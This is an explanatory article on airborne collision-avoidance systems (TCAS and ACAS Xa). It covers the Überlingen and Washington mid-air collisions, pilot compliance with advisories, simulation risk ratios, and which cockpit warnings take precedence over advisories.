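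The Tupolev's unit kept advising its crew to climb until the collision, so its messages restricted the Boeing to passing below, even though the Tupolev was descending. When TCAS told the Boeing's crew to descend faster, the recorded altitudes, though coarse, put the Tupolev slightly lower than the Boeing. The crew followed the instruction correctly, and the BFU found that the gap between the aircraft shrank as they did.

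TCAS can reverse both advisories if the first ones are failing. In the version aboard these aircraft, one condition for a reversal was that the aircraft about to be told to climb already had to be more than 100 feet above the other. The two aircraft stayed so close in altitude as they descended that TCAS never issued a reversal. Ladkin objects that two aircraft closing at about 700 knots while matching each other's altitude are obviously still on a collision course, so the conditions did not serve their purpose. Engineers had already developed a change to this logic, and the specialists' simulation showed that the changed version would have issued a reversal, which would have separated the aircraft if the Boeing's crew had followed it.

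The table also shows why the ban on manoeuvring opposite to an advisory is stricter than the duty to follow it. Suppose B's crew cannot climb. If they stay level while A descends, the gap is still 740 feet, half of the planned separation, but if they also descend, it is zero.

The difference matters, for example, when an aircraft is already at the maximum altitude for its weight. EUROCONTROL tells pilots not to assume they cannot climb, because they can trade some speed for height. Some TCAS II installations suppress the climb advisory in this situation and instead issue an advisory not to descend.

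According to the BFU, German guidance published in November 2000 already distinguished between disregarding an advisory and flying against it. Pilots could disregard an advisory if they had identified the other aircraft by sight and decided they did not need to deviate. Even then, they were never to manoeuvre in the opposite direction, because TCAS might be coordinating with the other aircraft without their knowledge.

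The present rule has no such exception for visual contact. Pilots may be looking at the wrong aircraft, and even the right one may be about to respond to its own advisory. The Tupolev's crew could see the Boeing. As the controller repeated the order to descend, their navigator said that the other aircraft was going to pass beneath them. The Boeing was descending on its TCAS advisory, but the Tupolev was descending too.

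When the copilot pointed out that TCAS was calling for a climb, the captain replied, "He is guiding us down", meaning the controller. The BFU considers that the captain may not have known that TCAS normally gives the other aircraft a complementary advisory. It also considers high expectations of air traffic control and reservations about TCAS as explanations, but cannot say which applied. The advisory also indicated where the Boeing was likely to go, but a pilot unaware of the coordination could easily see only two conflicting instructions for the Tupolev.

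### Ladkin's third aircraft

Ladkin opposed the BFU's recommendation to make obeying collision-avoidance advisories compulsory. Ladkin considers an ideally rational captain in the Tupolev, who uses all the information received and everything that correctly follows from it. Ladkin does not claim that the real captain reasoned this way.

The controller had mistakenly placed the Boeing at two o'clock, at flight level 360, while the crew could see it at ten o'clock, both on the TCAS display and outside. A rational captain could conclude that there was a third aircraft, which neither TCAS nor the crew had detected. The controller apparently knew where it was and had ordered a descent, so it might not be safe to stay level or to follow the TCAS instruction to climb.

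Climbing therefore risked a collision with an aircraft that the Tupolev's crew could not see. Descending took them towards the Boeing, but they could see it and might be able to avoid it. Ladkin argues that a rational captain with this information could prefer to descend.

There was no third aircraft, but the same problem could arise with a real one that the controller can see but TCAS cannot detect, for instance because its transponder has failed. If that aircraft is above, a crew that obeys an advisory to climb could fly into it. The controller's instruction to descend would then be based on vital information that TCAS lacked, and a crew required to follow TCAS regardless would have to ignore it.

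Ladkin also doubts whether TCAS can resolve every conflict it does detect. Researchers had proved its algorithms correct for two aircraft, but methods that resolve conflicts in pairs fail for some larger groups. Ladkin describes a case in which aircraft X and Y approach each other at the same level while a third, Z, descends towards them. TCAS tells Y to climb and X to descend. Y's climb creates a conflict with Z, so TCAS tells Y to climb faster and Z to keep descending. X and Z are now close together and both descending, and it was unclear whether TCAS could separate them. In Ladkin's view, making obedience compulsory before anyone had answered such questions was "at best premature and at worst potentially dangerous".

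### Replies to the objection

The argument doesn't explain the Überlingen crew's decision, because they acted before the controller gave the false position. They began to descend at 21:34:56 and were steepening the descent at 21:35:05, and he gave the false position at about 21:35:13. His first order had mentioned only "crossing traffic", and the crew had been watching the Boeing on their display for a minute and a half, so they had no reason yet to suspect a third aircraft.

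The false position could at most have justified continuing the descent. Even then, a crew that took five seconds to react and then levelled off with an acceleration of a quarter of normal gravity would have passed roughly 500 feet above the Boeing, based on the recorded altitude and rate of descent at 21:35:14.

The ideal captain's reasoning also overlooks what an advisory implies about the other aircraft. Someone who understands coordination can infer from an advisory to climb that the other aircraft, if it carries TCAS, can receive only a downward advisory. The Boeing was therefore probably about to descend too, so the Tupolev's crew could not safely descend on the assumption that it would stay level. They also could not rely on avoiding it by sight. Ladkin acknowledges that they could see only lights, with no indication of depth or altitude, and the BFU concluded that darkness and the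 closing speed ruled out a visual manoeuvre by either crew. The captain had to choose between a possible collision with an unseen aircraft and a likely one with the Boeing.

The controller also gave the supposed third aircraft's level, which was another clue. Controllers usually get this from a transponder, and TCAS can detect any aircraft whose transponder reports its altitude. The aircraft's absence from the display was therefore some evidence that the controller meant the Boeing, but not proof, because a TCAS display may omit some nearby traffic and a controller can also learn an aircraft's level by radio. A crew could hardly work through all this in the 20 seconds that remained.

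TCAS can take a third aircraft into account if that aircraft reports its altitude. According to EUROCONTROL, it can first consider a single advisory to pass above or below all the threats. Otherwise, it can combine restrictions so that the aircraft passes above one threat and below another. With one aircraft above and another below, for example, TCAS may issue an advisory to level off between them. The vertical speed indicator then shows red arcs on both sides of the permitted range.

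The unit coordinates separately with each TCAS-equipped threat and can strengthen or reverse its advisories. Encounters with several threats account for less than 1 per cent of resolution advisories. EUROCONTROL acknowledges that TCAS may not achieve its target distance from every aircraft, so Ladkin's doubt about a general guarantee remains reasonable. But that doubt does not make the controller's instruction safer, because the controller may not know about any of the advisories, and if a crew follows the instruction, TCAS may be unable to resolve a conflict it would otherwise have resolved.

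The difficult case is an aircraft that TCAS cannot detect. The figure of less than 1 per cent does not include such aircraft, and if one is directly in the path of the advisory, the controller's instruction may well be better. The rule allows a crew to refuse a manoeuvre that would endanger their aircraft, so a crew with good reason to believe there is traffic above could decline to climb, but they still could not descend. If they stayed level, they would be about 740 feet from an aircraft that followed its own advisory downwards, as the table shows.

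That would not help if the undetected aircraft were at the same level, as the controller's message implied over Überlingen. A turn ordered by the controller might help, but only if the controller knew exactly where that aircraft was. An order based on the false position that night could have turned the Tupolev the wrong way.

Some of Ladkin's own proposals support a common rule. They include automatic reports of advisories to controllers, and procedures that are consistent at least within each region, so that any two crews in an encounter have the same understanding of what to do. The crews would lose that understanding if each captain could decide whether a possible third aircraft justified going against TCAS. The other crew would be following an advisory based on a manoeuvre the captain had decided not to make, with no reliable way of finding out in time.

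## How much safety does obeying bring, and how often do pilots obey?

In simulations of European traffic, TCAS removes about 95 per cent of the collision risk if crews respond to advisories as its designers assumed, and more than 99 per cent if both aircraft carry it. In practice, only about 55 per cent of crews are doing what an advisory requires eight seconds after it is issued. Most of the others are changing their vertical speed in the right direction, but too little.

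### The risk ratio

Dangerous encounters are too rare for recorded flights alone to show how well TCAS works, so researchers simulate them and count near mid-air collisions. A near mid-air collision occurs when two aircraft are within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically at the same time. The risk ratio is the number of near mid-air collisions with TCAS divided by the number without it. A ratio of zero would mean that TCAS prevented them all, and a ratio of 100 per cent would mean that it had no overall benefit.

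The risk ratio adds two kinds of failure. Unresolved risk comes from near collisions that TCAS fails to prevent. Induced risk comes from near collisions that an advisory causes in encounters that would have been harmless. If TCAS prevents 970 of 1,000 near collisions that would otherwise happen but causes 10 new ones, the unresolved risk is 3 per cent, the induced risk is 1 per cent and the risk ratio is 4 per cent.

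By this definition Überlingen was an induced collision, because the aircraft would have passed about 1,100 feet apart if the Boeing's crew had received no advisory. But the same encounter would be a success in a simulation where both crews follow TCAS. The risk ratio therefore depends heavily on how the simulated pilots behave.

### How the simulations work

The most detailed recent European figures come from EUROCONTROL's *European Airborne Collision Avoidance System (ACAS) Xa Change Proposal (CP)1 validation report* (2022), which compares ACAS Xa with TCAS II version 7.1. The researchers selected 22,876 close encounters from over 12 million flight hours of radar data from nine countries, almost all from 2015 and 2016. They tabulated features such as the aircraft's movements and how far apart they passed. Where the data showed that TCAS had issued an advisory, they removed its effect so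 that the tables would describe flights without TCAS.

A computer then drew new encounters at random from these tables. It set the horizontal distance at the closest point to less than 500 feet, so that a near collision depended only on the vertical gap. TCAS changes that gap but hardly affects the horizontal distance. The safety simulations used nine million such encounters, and the study as a whole represents about thirty billion flight hours.

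The 2022 study simulated crews who respond as the international standard assumes, with a five-second delay before the first manoeuvre and a faster, harder response if TCAS strengthens or reverses the advisory. Its only other model was a variant in which one of the two crews does not respond. It did not use the "typical" pilot model described in the SESAR Joint Undertaking's *SESAR Solution 11-A1 Contextual Note* (2019), which includes a wider range of responses seen in practice.

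The main result is a "logic" risk ratio, which measures how well the software chooses advisories. It excludes the risk from crews who ignore advisories and from TCAS units that fail in flight. Every encounter involves only two aircraft, at least one of them under air traffic control, and there is no wind. The researchers had too few recordings of encounters between three or more aircraft to build a reliable European model, so they relied on tests done for the ACAS Xa standard.

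A model can also omit a dangerous kind of encounter. EUROCONTROL acknowledges that its previous model did not adequately represent encounters like Überlingen. A low risk ratio is therefore good evidence about the kinds of encounter in the model, but weaker evidence about unusual ones.

### Results for TCAS and ACAS Xa

Both systems prevent the great majority of near collisions, and ACAS Xa does somewhat better overall:

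| | TCAS II version 7.1 | ACAS Xa |
|---|---|---|
| Logic risk ratio, all encounters | About 4.9% | 3.7% to 4.2% |
| Logic risk ratio, both aircraft carry a system | Below 0.2% | Below 0.2% |
| Very close encounters in radar data with no advisory to change the flight path | 2 of 86 | 13 of 86 |
| Resolution advisories with less than 5 seconds' notice from a traffic advisory, other aircraft without a system | 71 | 104 |

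The lower figure for ACAS Xa applies when the other aircraft broadcasts its position by ADS-B. The remaining risk is then about 24 per cent lower than with TCAS, compared with about 16 per cent when the other aircraft does not broadcast. ACAS Xa also issues about 60 per cent fewer advisories.

Nearly all the remaining risk comes from encounters with aircraft that have no collision-avoidance system. The simulations without TCAS had 3,835 near collisions, and a risk ratio of 4.9 per cent means that about 188 remain with TCAS. Encounters between two TCAS aircraft accounted for about 2,280 of the original near collisions but only about 4 of the remaining ones. That leaves about 184 of the other 1,555, a risk ratio of roughly 12 per cent.

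ACAS Xa does worse than TCAS in some encounters between 5,000 and 13,500 feet when both aircraft carry a system. This happens when one aircraft is chasing the other vertically, with both climbing or both descending. ACAS Xa sometimes advises levelling off, which takes the aircraft through the other's altitude. The difference is statistically clear, but only about a tenth of the overall benefit of ACAS Xa. When the researchers added errors to the surveillance data, ACAS Xa did 39 per cent worse than TCAS in this altitude band against aircraft without ADS-B. Their confidence in that result was 94 per cent, just below their target of 95.

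ACAS Xa also failed one of the European acceptance criteria because it issued an advisory in only 85 per cent of very close encounters, below the required 95 per cent. The aircraft in the missed encounters converged very slowly, and the simulations showed no resulting increase in collision risk. EUROCONTROL still recommended accepting ACAS Xa, but also teaching crews that another aircraft may pass very close without an advisory. It recommended monitoring the system throughout its service life because flight tests can miss faults in tracking other aircraft. Two such faults in new TCAS equipment had taken more than a year to find and correct.

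### When one crew does not respond

ACAS Xa has its largest advantage over TCAS when both aircraft carry a collision-avoidance system but one crew ignores its advisory. The safety benefit is then about 47 per cent greater, whether or not the other aircraft has ADS-B. This figure is relative to TCAS and is not the share of collisions from ignored advisories that ACAS Xa would prevent.

Version 7.1 of TCAS was a response to pilots who did not follow advisories. Version 7.0 could fail to reverse an advisory when the other aircraft moved the same way, as at Überlingen. It also had an unclear spoken advisory, "adjust vertical speed, adjust", which meant "climb or descend more slowly", but some pilots climbed or descended faster instead. EUROCONTROL's *Collision risk due to TCAS safety issues* (2010) estimated from recent incidents that these two problems together would cause one collision every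 9.5 years, more than seven times the tolerable rate for catastrophic equipment failures.

Version 7.1 replaced the unclear wording with "level off, level off" and began checking whether each aircraft was responding. EUROCONTROL's *TCAS RA not Followed* (2017) explains that this check can trigger a reversal from ten seconds after the first advisory until four seconds before the closest point of approach. At Überlingen, that would have allowed a reversal between about 21:35:06 and 21:35:28.

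If one crew disobeys its advisory, TCAS can protect the other crew by reversing theirs. On 20 November 2011 a controller misread the altitude labels on the radar display and cleared a Finnair Boeing 757 to descend towards a Thomas Cook Boeing 757. The Finnair crew kept descending despite an advisory to climb, and reported that they had the other aircraft in sight throughout. The Thomas Cook crew had correctly begun to descend, so TCAS reversed their advisory and they climbed instead.

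### How crews respond in practice

*The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs, TCAS mode selection* (Michalski and Drozdowski, 2022) examined a year of radar data from the busiest part of European airspace. The data covered more than nine million flight hours and included details of advisories that aircraft transponders had sent to ground radars. The researchers excluded corrupted messages and advisories shorter than eight seconds, which may not give a pilot time to respond. That left 1,176 first advisories. The researchers could not judge 144 of these, which only prohibited certain vertical speeds, because the messages did not include the limits.

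Pilots' responses were assessed in two ways. Method A compares the aircraft's vertical speed with the speed the advisory required, regardless of how fast the aircraft was climbing or descending when the advisory came. Method B allows for that starting speed, a five-second reaction time and the normal acceleration. Both methods allow for errors in the measured speed.

| Response to the first advisory | Method A, after 8 s | Method A, after 12 s | Method B, after 8 s | Method B, after 12 s |
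|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 38% | 55% | 55% | 54% |
| Too weak | 24% | 17% | 31% | 28% |
| None | Not separate | Not separate | 9% | 6% |
| Opposite | 34% | 17% | 1% | 1% |
| Excessive | 5% | 11% | 4% | 11% |

If an aircraft is climbing at 2,100 feet per minute when TCAS instructs the pilot to level off, a pilot who reacts after five seconds can slow the climb to about 650 feet per minute by the eighth second. Method B counts this response as correct, but Method A can count it as opposite because the aircraft is still climbing. Michalski and Drozdowski think Method A may exaggerate the number of opposite responses, though they would need data from the aircraft to confirm this. The international controllers' federation, IFATCA, nevertheless cites the 34 per cent figure as part of an alarming trend.

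Method B gives a fairer picture of the pilots' actions, but its figure of 1 per cent leaves out some violations. It counts a response as opposite only if the crew changes vertical speed in the wrong direction. ICAO's rule also forbids crews to continue an existing climb or descent against the advisory. In the radar data, 81 aircraft were already moving the wrong way when their crews received an advisory to climb or descend. Eight seconds later, nine had not measurably changed their vertical speed, and three were moving faster in the wrong direction.

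Crews had the most trouble with advisories to climb or descend. Under Method B, 30 per cent of responses to climb advisories and 34 per cent of responses to descend advisories were correct after eight seconds, compared with 62 to 69 per cent for advisories to level off. Of 38 aircraft flying level when the advisory came, 24 showed no response. Overall, airline crews responded correctly 59 per cent of the time and business-jet crews 40 per cent.

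These figures have a wide margin of error. The radar system processed new positions every four seconds and the advisories carried no time stamp, so the eight-second mark could be off by several seconds. The overall Method B figure also covers only 894 advisories, but a later breakdown in the same study includes 1,029 and gives almost the same proportions.

The data also give some direct evidence that following an advisory helps. In close encounters with a single advisory to climb, the two aircraft whose crews followed it had an average vertical separation of 625 feet from the other aircraft. The 17 whose crews did not respond averaged 297 feet, and one came within 24 feet. The pattern was similar for advisories to descend, but the numbers are too small to measure the benefit reliably.

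Some crews would not have received a resolution advisory to obey. In a two-week sample of 122,068 airline flights, TCAS was off, missing or out of service on 1.4 per cent. On another 0.6 per cent, it was set to give only traffic advisories, probably by mistake in most cases.

### Why crews do not follow advisories

Radar shows what an aircraft did but not why, so EUROCONTROL surveyed 3,800 pilots from 90 countries about the five years to 2017. According to SKYbrary's *TCAS RA Survey*, the answers suggest that crews do not follow about 11 per cent of advisories. This result is closer to the radar study's than it seems, because pilots who responded too gently may well have believed that they followed the advisory, and Method B found no response or an opposite one in about 10 per cent of cases.

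The most common reason for not following an advisory, given in 45 per cent of cases, was that the pilots had seen the other aircraft or were avoiding it by sight. Seeing the other aircraft was not a valid reason. In another 15 per cent the advisory ended before the pilots could respond, and in 11 per cent they were close to the ground. The survey's analysts considered about 38 per cent of the cases potentially legitimate, including those involving terrain, very short advisories or limits on the aircraft's performance.

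A controller's instruction was not among the three most common reasons for disobeying, so as a separate reason it can account for at most 11 per cent of those cases. Since pilots disobeyed 11 per cent of advisories overall, that is at most about 1.2 per cent of all advisories. The estimate depends on pilots' memories and on which pilots chose to answer, but it suggests that crews disobey TCAS much more often because they trust their own eyes than because they trust the controller.

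Such cases can still be very dangerous. On 10 June 2011, a controller's error put a Germanwings Airbus and a Hahn Air business jet on conflicting paths over Switzerland. The Hahn Air crew received an advisory to climb but followed the controller's clearance to descend. The aircraft passed 50 feet apart vertically and 0.6 nautical miles horizontally, and neither crew saw the other plane. Both Hahn Air pilots were experienced managers at the airline, and investigators could not explain why they had ignored company procedures.

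EUROCONTROL chose seven incidents to illustrate failures to follow advisories, and in three of them the crew followed the controller's instructions instead. Because these incidents were chosen as examples, they don't show how common the problem is. EUROCONTROL's review of 90 serious losses of separation in cruising flight is better evidence. Crews had failed to follow an advisory in two of the seven most severe cases in that review.

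Even a modest rate of disobedience can outweigh an improvement in the software. When the other aircraft has no collision-avoidance system, only one crew can respond to an advisory. If that crew ignores 11 per cent of its advisories, and each ignored advisory leaves the original risk unchanged, the risk ratio rises from about 12 to 22 per cent. Switching to ACAS Xa would reduce it only to about 19 per cent, even if the other aircraft always had ADS-B, whereas perfect obedience to TCAS would bring it back to 12. This probably exaggerates the effect of disobedience, because some of the ignored advisories ended almost at once and some crews really could see the other aircraft.

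More precise figures may come from airlines' flight recorders. The airlines' trade association, IATA, planned to add Method B to its data-sharing service in 2025 so that participating airlines could track their crews' responses.

### Advisories that seem unnecessary

Pilots and controllers complain that many advisories are unnecessary. According to EUROCONTROL, in more than two-thirds of European cases the aircraft still had their required separation when the advisory came. About 65 per cent of the advisories in the radar study were instructions to level off. Crews who get these were typically about to level off anyway, so the advisory looks to them like a false alarm.

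But pilots can tell only afterwards whether an advisory was necessary, because aircraft do not always keep to their cleared levels. In February 2011, for example, an Air Inuit Dash 8 left its assigned level over the coast of Hudson Bay and moved towards another aircraft 1,000 feet away. Its crew had used the wrong flight-director mode to hold their altitude.

TCAS also has to issue advisories before the aircraft lose separation. An aircraft climbing at 2,100 feet per minute covers the last 1,000 feet to the other's level in less than 29 seconds, so an advisory issued after the vertical gap fell below 1,000 feet would give less warning than the 35 seconds TCAS normally allows at high altitude. An advisory can therefore be correct even if the aircraft were still separated when it was issued.

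Frequent unnecessary advisories may teach pilots to ignore necessary ones. An optional Airbus function, TCAS Alert Prevention, reduces unnecessary advisories by automatically slowing the climb or descent near the selected level, so that TCAS is less likely to predict a collision. ACAS Xa instead changes the alerting software. It reduces advisories by 60 per cent, which should make the remaining ones more credible, but it issues no advisory in some very close encounters where TCAS would have issued one.

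### Letting the autopilot fly the advisory

Airbus has also linked TCAS to the autopilot. If the autopilot is on when an advisory comes, it flies the required climb, descent or level-off, though the pilots can still disconnect it and take control. If they are flying by hand, the flight director displays steering cues for following the advisory.

Automatic responses address the most common failure in the radar data, where crews moved the right way but too slowly or too gently. The SESAR Joint Undertaking simulated automatic responses for all types of aircraft with TCAS, not just Airbus models. It found significant benefits if the response began within four seconds, compared with the five seconds the standard allows a human pilot. An ICAO regional safety advisory urges Airbus operators to use the automatic function as much as possible.

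Having the autopilot follow advisories may also help crews who would otherwise do nothing. A pilot flying by hand has to act to obey an advisory, but the autopilot flies the correct manoeuvre even if the crew is hesitant or distracted. A crew can still disconnect it because they have the wrong aircraft in sight or because a controller has ordered them the other way.

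## Which warnings outrank the advisory, and why?

Stall, windshear and terrain warnings take precedence over a resolution advisory because TCAS has little or no data about those dangers. TCAS also does not issue these advisories close to the ground, even when no other warning is active. That limit contributed to a collision near Washington on 29 January 2025 that killed 67 people.

### Stall, windshear and terrain

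A wing stalls when it meets the air at too steep an angle and loses much of its lift. A stall warning alerts the crew to an approaching stall, often by shaking the control column. They must lower the nose, even if they lose height. TCAS tracks the aircraft's altitude and vertical speed, but has no data on how close the wing is to stalling. Its logic is based on an aircraft that can climb at 2,500 feet per minute if an advisory strengthens. A heavy aircraft in thin air may be unable to climb that fast, and a crew who keep pulling the nose up to reach that rate can cause a stall.

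Windshear is a sharp change of wind over a short distance. An aircraft that flies out of a headwind into a tailwind loses airspeed, and with it lift, within seconds. This is most dangerous just after take-off or before landing. A reactive warning sounds when the aircraft is already in windshear, while a predictive one uses the weather radar to detect it ahead. To escape, the crew apply full thrust and raise the nose. TCAS has no wind data, so it could call for a descent when the aircraft is already having trouble staying airborne.

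The older terrain warning system (GPWS) relies on a radio altimeter, which measures height above the surface directly below. GPWS sounds if, for example, the aircraft is sinking too fast or the ground is rising too quickly. The newer type (TAWS) also compares the aircraft's position with a stored map of the terrain ahead. At the command "pull up", the crew climb as steeply as they can. TCAS also uses the radio altimeter but has no terrain map, so it cannot take account of a ridge two miles ahead.

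These dangers are also more certain than a collision with another aircraft. Researchers at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory estimated that only about one near mid-air collision in ten would be an actual collision, in work for *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), the US National Transportation Safety Board's report on the Washington accident. An aircraft that keeps flying towards a mountain will hit it, whereas another aircraft may miss by chance, and its crew can get out of the way.

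The responses to terrain and windshear warnings both take the aircraft upwards, so they agree with an advisory to climb but conflict with one to descend or level off. In a stall, the crew have to lower the nose, which conflicts with an advisory to climb. This may mean descending against the advisory, which the European rule forbids without stating an exception, but ICAO's note on precedence gives the stall warning priority.

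### Automatic suppression and the pilot's choice

When a terrain or windshear warning begins, TCAS switches automatically to traffic advisories only. It removes any resolution advisory from the display and replaces it with a silent traffic advisory, so the pilots do not hear "descend" and "pull up" together. It stays in this mode until 10 seconds after the warning ends. The text of EUROCONTROL's guide says that TCAS announces new traffic advisories aloud during those 10 seconds, but the notes to a table say that it does not.

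In the published procedures, a stall warning does not suppress TCAS advisories. TCAS can keep commanding a climb, so the pilots themselves must put the stall first.

Whether a warning removes the advisory also matters to the other aircraft. A TCAS unit restricts the other aircraft only while it has a resolution advisory. Once a terrain warning has removed the advisory, the other unit treats the aircraft as one without TCAS and can respond freely to the sudden climb. But if a crew descend to recover from a stall while their unit is still advising a climb, the other aircraft remains restricted to passing below, as the Boeing was over Überlingen. Version 7.1 checks for crews who are not responding and may then reverse the advisories, but only if enough time remains.

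Certification rules confirm part of this order. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) requires a terrain warning system's alerts to be consistent with those of other systems, and gives a table of priorities for doing so. The table assigns numbers to 23 alerts. A reactive windshear warning is first, followed by three terrain warnings. Predictive windshear is only eighth, below the call-out for an engine failure. The two kinds of TCAS advisory are at the bottom, without numbers.

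But the table has no entry for a stall and does not mention the switch to traffic advisories. The evidence for the switch comes from pilot training guidance. ICAO described it in the 1997 training objectives, and the UK CAA's *GM1 SPO.OP.205 Airborne collision avoidance system (ACAS)* repeats the description almost unchanged.

### Height limits

TCAS withholds its advisories in stages as an aircraft approaches the ground. The height limit for each stage is 100 feet below its nominal value for a descending aircraft and 100 feet above it for a climbing one. Without this margin, advisories could switch on and off repeatedly as an aircraft flew level over hilly country.

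| Alert withheld | Nominal height above ground | When descending | When climbing |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Increase descent" | 1,550 feet | 1,450 feet | 1,650 feet |
| "Descend" | 1,100 feet | 1,000 feet | 1,200 feet |
| All resolution advisories | 1,000 feet | 900 feet | 1,100 feet |
| Spoken traffic advisories | 500 feet | 400 feet | 600 feet |

These are EUROCONTROL's figures. ICAO's training objectives and the UK CAA give 1,450 feet as the nominal limit for "increase descent", but their other figures are the same.

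Suppose an airliner 1,600 feet above the ground, with another aircraft close above it, is descending at 2,500 feet per minute on an "increase descent" advisory. About four seconds later it passes 1,450 feet, and TCAS weakens the advisory to "descend", which requires 1,500 feet per minute. If the crew fly at that rate, they reach 1,000 feet after another 18 seconds. The advisory then changes to "monitor vertical speed", which in this case means only that they must not climb.

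Four seconds later, at 900 feet, TCAS removes the advisory. The other aircraft may be as close as before, but its symbol changes from red to yellow with no spoken announcement, not even "clear of conflict". EUROCONTROL advises crews to keep watching for the other aircraft and to ask the controller for help. Below 400 feet, a new traffic advisory would appear only on the display.

On a normal approach, an airliner descends at roughly 700 feet per minute, so it spends the last minute and a quarter of its flight below 900 feet. During that time, TCAS cannot give the crew instructions for avoiding other aircraft, even though traffic converges near runways.

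The danger of hitting the ground explains why TCAS stops issuing descend advisories, but not why it also stops issuing climb advisories. EUROCONTROL's other reason is that an alert could distract the crew at a critical stage of the flight. In *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*, a presentation to the NTSB's board, Wagner (2026) describes the limits as a trade-off to reduce nuisance alerts.

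Many of those alerts came from aircraft on the ground. Under the original limits, aircraft waiting to take off triggered resolution advisories in aircraft coming in to land. Mode S transponders can now report whether an aircraft is on the ground, and this information can be used to filter out many of these alerts. According to the NTSB, nobody adjusted the limits to make use of it.

### Aircraft that cannot comply

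TCAS II installations that withhold climb advisories at high altitude may also withhold them when the aircraft's flaps and landing gear are set for landing. The manufacturer and regulator decide these limits for each aircraft type during certification, and installers then set them in the wiring. TCAS could instead use live performance data from the flight-management computer, but few aircraft have that connection.

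ACAS Xa does not use these limits, so a crew at their aircraft's maximum altitude may receive a climb advisory that they can follow only in part. They are still expected to try, but must stop if a stall warning sounds.

After an engine failure or during an emergency descent, the aircraft's manual may call for the crew to switch TCAS to traffic advisories only. They then receive no resolution advisories, but their unit also cannot restrict the other aircraft based on a manoeuvre they are unable to make.

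A crew may not have time to change the mode. Suppose an engine has failed at high altitude, the aircraft can no longer maintain both its height and its speed, and TCAS calls for a climb. The crew cannot climb, but they must still avoid descending if they can. By letting the speed fall, they may be able to stay level until the other aircraft has passed.

### The collision near Washington National

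On the evening of 29 January 2025, American Airlines flight 5342 was approaching Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport with 64 people aboard. It was a CRJ700 regional jet, operated by PSA Airlines. The controller had asked the crew to land on runway 33 instead of runway 1, which took them across a helicopter route along the Potomac. A US Army Black Hawk with a crew of three was flying down that route. Its crew had told the controller they could see the airliner and would keep clear of it, an arrangement known as visual separation.

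The NTSB reconstructed the last half-minute from the flight recorders, the radar data and the tower's recordings:

| Seconds before the collision | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 | The controller's conflict alert begins |
| 20 | The controller asks the helicopter crew whether they see the airliner |
| About 20 | TCAS announces "traffic, traffic" aboard the airliner, 448 feet above the ground |
| 17 | The controller tells the helicopter to pass behind the airliner, but a transmission from the helicopter blocks most of the message |
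| 15 | The helicopter crew report an aircraft in sight, and the controller again approves visual separation |
| 1 | The airliner's pilots pull the nose up sharply |

The traffic advisory was the only alert that the airliner's crew received from TCAS. The aircraft kept converging, but TCAS issued no resolution advisory because the airliner was already below 900 feet. If the traffic advisory had come about six seconds later, it would not have been spoken, because the airliner, at its rate of descent, would have been below the 400-foot limit for spoken alerts.

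The crew were not permitted to manoeuvre on a traffic advisory alone, and they had little time to look for the helicopter. According to Bramble (2026), in *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*, another presentation to the board, the captain was turning onto the final approach by hand while controlling speed and height. The first officer was checking that the approach remained stable and was probably also watching an aircraft take off from the intersecting runway. The controller had never told them about the helicopter, and they could not hear its crew, who were using another frequency.

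The NTSB later had two other PSA crews fly the approach in a simulator, with the same traffic advisory and instructions to spend five seconds looking for the traffic. One captain abandoned the landing because the aircraft had become too high during the search. Both pilots in that crew rated the workload intolerable, even without the gusty wind of the accident night.

A pilot who does not know about the height limit may also misread the absence of a resolution advisory after a traffic advisory. Normally, it means that TCAS does not predict an imminent collision. Below 900 feet, however, TCAS does not give resolution advisories even when a collision is imminent. Investigators asked five PSA pilots for the height at which TCAS stops giving resolution advisories on descent, and only one knew it, although it was in the airline's manual.

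### Whether a resolution advisory would have helped

The shortest normal warning from a resolution advisory is about 15 seconds. If TCAS had issued a climb advisory that long before the aircraft met, and the crew had made the standard response after five seconds, they would have had 10 seconds to stop descending and start climbing. The airliner would have been about 550 feet above the ground when the aircraft met, roughly 270 feet above the helicopter, which was at 278 feet. That gap is close to TCAS's 300-foot target at low altitude, and the manoeuvre would also have taken the airliner away from the ground.

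Lincoln Laboratory tested the question more thoroughly by simulating the encounter at least 100 times for each combination of equipment, varying the errors in the surveillance data. The simulated pilots ignored traffic advisories and obeyed every resolution advisory after a five-second delay.

| Simulated change | Fall in the risk of a near mid-air collision |
|---|---|
| TCAS II on the airliner, with resolution advisories down to 300 feet | More than 65% |
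| ACAS Xa on the airliner, with resolution advisories down to 300 feet | More than 90% |
| ACAS Xr on the helicopter, with the airliner's TCAS unchanged | More than 50% |

ACAS Xr, a version for helicopters, is still under development. ACAS Xa would have given the airliner's crew a traffic advisory eight seconds earlier but still no resolution advisory, because its current height limits are the same as those of TCAS II.

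These figures are good evidence about this encounter, but they do not show how often a lower limit would interrupt safe landings elsewhere. A climb advisory at 400 feet ends the approach, and TCAS may raise an alarm even when a helicopter crew can see the airliner and is keeping clear. Lower limits would also expose crews near the runway to false advisories, like those reported near Washington in March 2025.

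But calling an alert a nuisance can hide a real danger. Between January 2018 and February 2025, aeroplanes and helicopters on the two routes near the airport came within 1,000 feet of each other 4,067 times, and within 500 feet 348 times. With lower limits, TCAS might have interrupted some of those landings needlessly, but it would also have produced a record of how often the helicopter route brought aircraft dangerously close together.

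### Findings, recommendations and the response since

The NTSB blamed the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, for placing a helicopter route so close to an approach path and for failing to act on evidence of the risk. A helicopter flying at the route's published maximum of 200 feet over the eastern shoreline would have had only about 75 feet of vertical separation from an airliner approaching runway 33. The board also blamed excessive reliance on visual separation, the helicopter crew's failure to keep clear, the workload in the tower, and the Army's failure to warn its pilots about altimeter errors. It did not treat TCAS's height limit as the main cause, but it did list the limits of the collision-avoidance equipment as a contributing factor, because TCAS had worked as designed and was still ineffective in this situation.

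The board made 33 new recommendations to the FAA. Several concern collision avoidance:

- require the appropriate version of ACAS X on new aircraft that must carry TCAS, and retrofit existing ones;
- study whether ACAS Xa could safely give both kinds of advisory at lower heights and, if it could, require aircraft to have the change;
- make traffic advisories announce where the other aircraft is, instead of just "traffic, traffic";
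- require aircraft to receive ADS-B position broadcasts, with a traffic display and audible alerts, wherever they must already transmit them.

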